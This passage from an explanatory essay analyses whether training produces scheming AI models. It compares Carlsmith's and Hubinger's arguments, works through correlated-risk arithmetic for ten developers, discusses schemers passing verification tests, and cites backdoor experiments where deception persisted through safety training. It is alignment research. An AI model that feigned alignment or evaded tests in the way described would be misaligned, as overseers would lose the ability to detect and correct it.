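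Carlsmith reaches nearly the opposite view of the same two cases. When comparing finished models, Carlsmith thinks a schemer's simpler goal would make the model only very slightly simpler. Any capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, so a simpler goal saves only some of the bits used to specify which concept is the goal. Even if a model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits could pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. Carlsmith expects the extra reasoning a schemer has to do to matter more, so a direct comparison would favour non-schemers. Carlsmith worries more about scheming if training can happen upon a schemer's goal early and then get stuck there.

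Low path dependence would therefore be somewhat reassuring under Carlsmith's assumptions but not under Hubinger's. Carlsmith and Hubinger disagree about which solution training favours, and comparing training runs with different seeds on ordinary tasks can't show who is right.

Seed experiments don't cleanly show which case we are in, either. Carlsmith separates whether a new seed changes the result from whether training is restricted by having to build a model step by step. Drawing a solution at random from a varied set would give different results with different seeds, even without a step-by-step process. Conversely, every seed could lead through the same early stages to the same schemer, when a process able to skip those stages might have found something else.

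### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each train an advanced model, and each model has a 30% chance of being a schemer. If the results are independent, the chance that none of the ten is a schemer is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If instead all ten training runs lead to the same kind of solution, and there is a 30% chance that this solution is a schemer, the chance that none is a schemer is 70%, and the chance that all ten are schemers is 30%.

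| | Independent results | One shared result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of schemers | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of no schemers | 3% | 70% |
| Chance of at least one schemer | 97% | 30% |
| Chance that all ten are schemers | 0.0006% | 30% |
| Chance that the next model is a schemer, after one verified non-schemer | 30% | 0% |
| Chance that the next model is a schemer, after one verified schemer | 30% | 100% |

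In the first column, the 30% is how often training produces a schemer, and we could know it exactly without knowing how the next run will turn out. In the second, it is our uncertainty about what this kind of training always produces.

Real cases would fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the chance that any one model is a schemer and *r* is the correlation between the results of two runs, then after one verified non-schemer, the chance that the next model is a schemer is *p*(1 − *r*). With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.8, that chance falls from 30% to 6%. After one verified schemer, the chance is instead *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), which is 86% for the same values. Strong correlation therefore makes the first reliable verification very valuable, whatever the result.

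Reliable verification is the hard part, because schemers try to pass. Suppose non-schemers always pass a certain test and schemers pass it 90% of the time. One pass lowers the chance of a schemer only from 30% to about 28%. If all ten developers have the same kind of model and all ten pass, the chance falls to 13%, assuming schemers fail independently of each other. But models with a shared solution may also fail the same tests. If they always pass or fail together, ten passes are no more informative than one, and the chance stays at about 28%.

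Whether independent or shared results are safer depends on how schemers cause harm. If one schemer is enough for a disaster, shared results are much safer, because the chance of at least one schemer is 30% rather than the 97% for independent results. But shared results are much worse if the danger is that no trustworthy model will be left to catch the schemers, since ten independent runs would almost never all produce schemers.

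Published arguments sometimes assume independence without discussing it. *The polarity problem*, a draft on whether one dominant AI or many competing ones would be safer, assumes for illustration that each new artificial general intelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. With ten such systems, the chance that at least one shares them is 65% if the outcomes are independent, but only 10% if all ten systems have the same outcome.

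Developers also use different data and methods, so ten developers will usually produce more varied models than ten seeds of one recipe. But developers who fine-tune the same pretrained model start with part of their solution in common, and deployed copies of one finished model all have the same solution.

### Which premises a smaller set weakens

A small reachable set directly weakens only the third of the counting argument's three premises, that training can produce solutions from all over the compatible set, roughly in proportion to their numbers. If nearly all seeds lead to a few solutions, many of the goals in the count are not realistic outcomes of training. This also somewhat weakens the hazy argument, because training may never follow some of the "many ways" to become a schemer.

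A smaller reachable set does not affect the first two premises. Schemers may still outnumber non-schemers in the compatible set, and good performance in training may still not distinguish them.

We can't tell which solutions remain just from knowing that the set is smaller. Suppose there are a million schemer solutions and a thousand non-schemer solutions, all equally likely. If narrowing removes 99.9% of each, a thousand schemers and one non-schemer remain, and the chance of a schemer is unchanged. If narrowing instead leaves ten schemers and ninety non-schemers, the chance falls to 10%. Whether narrowing removes a larger share of schemers than of non-schemers matters much more than how many solutions remain.

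The strict argument's second assumption, that each compatible solution is equally likely to be the one training favours, can hold even if only one solution is reachable. Someone who accepts it can agree that every seed finds the same solution and still expect a schemer. Critics therefore have to reject this assumption of indifference, as Belrose and Pope do, or show what training favours. Evidence that training narrows the set helps with this only if it also shows which kinds of solution training favours. The digit experiment did show this, since the solutions that training found were far more accurate on new images than a typical compatible solution. But this is a preference for rules that generalise, and Hubinger regards playing along in training as such a rule, because it is a simple strategy that does well on a great variety of tasks.

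### Does human text favour benign solutions?

Pretraining on human writing might supply the missing direction. When a model learns to predict existing text, its predictions don't affect what comes next, so it can't gain anything later by predicting badly now. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that gradient descent should therefore push against long-term goals. A slightly longer-term goal wouldn't make deception worthwhile, but it would compete with the immediate task and lower the model's score. Because training changes the model in small steps, the model would have to get past these intermediate stages to become a schemer.

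Hubinger also thinks that pretraining alone probably won't produce schemers, because predicting text is a simple goal and a schemer's goal would be at most slightly simpler. Carlsmith finds part of this puzzling, since it isn't clear why "predict the next token" should be much simpler than "get a high reward".

Pretraining also teaches a model what people mean by honesty and helpfulness. Fine-tuning then has to make these concepts guide the model's behaviour, which may take only a small change to the weights. Belrose and Pope expect a model's apparent goals to follow the patterns of behaviour in its training data, which developers can inspect and choose. If they are right, and if fine-tuned models inherit most of their dispositions from pretraining, a small reachable set would be good news, because nearly every run would start with the same benign dispositions and stay close to them.

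The best reply is that learning what people want during pretraining makes it easier to produce a convincing schemer as well as a helpful model. In Hubinger's high-path-dependence case, a model avoids deception most securely if it acquires the right goal before it understands its own training. Pretraining tends to reverse this order, because the model learns a great deal about the world, including how people train AI systems, before fine-tuning gives it complicated goals.

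Human writing also contains bad examples. Carlsmith points out that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get ahead, and that the text includes their behaviour. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data can illustrate contradictory goals and that researchers don't know which will dominate in unfamiliar situations. A critic in the same discussion objected that the human comparison proves little unless training gives AI systems ways of thinking similar to ours.

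Later stages of training also weaken the case from pretraining. A model trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks can affect what happens next, so it can raise its score by giving up a little now for a larger gain later. Carlsmith's 25% estimate is for goal-directed models trained on varied, long tasks, not for models that only predict text. One critic of counting arguments conceded that direct and intensive training on outcomes may well produce models that persistently pursue goals, though not necessarily the kind that people have feared.

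Some evidence suggests that later training doesn't always remove deception once a model has it. Hubinger cited experiments in which researchers trained models to behave badly when given a hidden cue, then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared in small models but persisted in large ones. Critics replied that the researchers had planted this behaviour, and that deception which arose as a means to some other goal might respond differently to training. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a large model could remain a schemer than that ordinary training would produce one.
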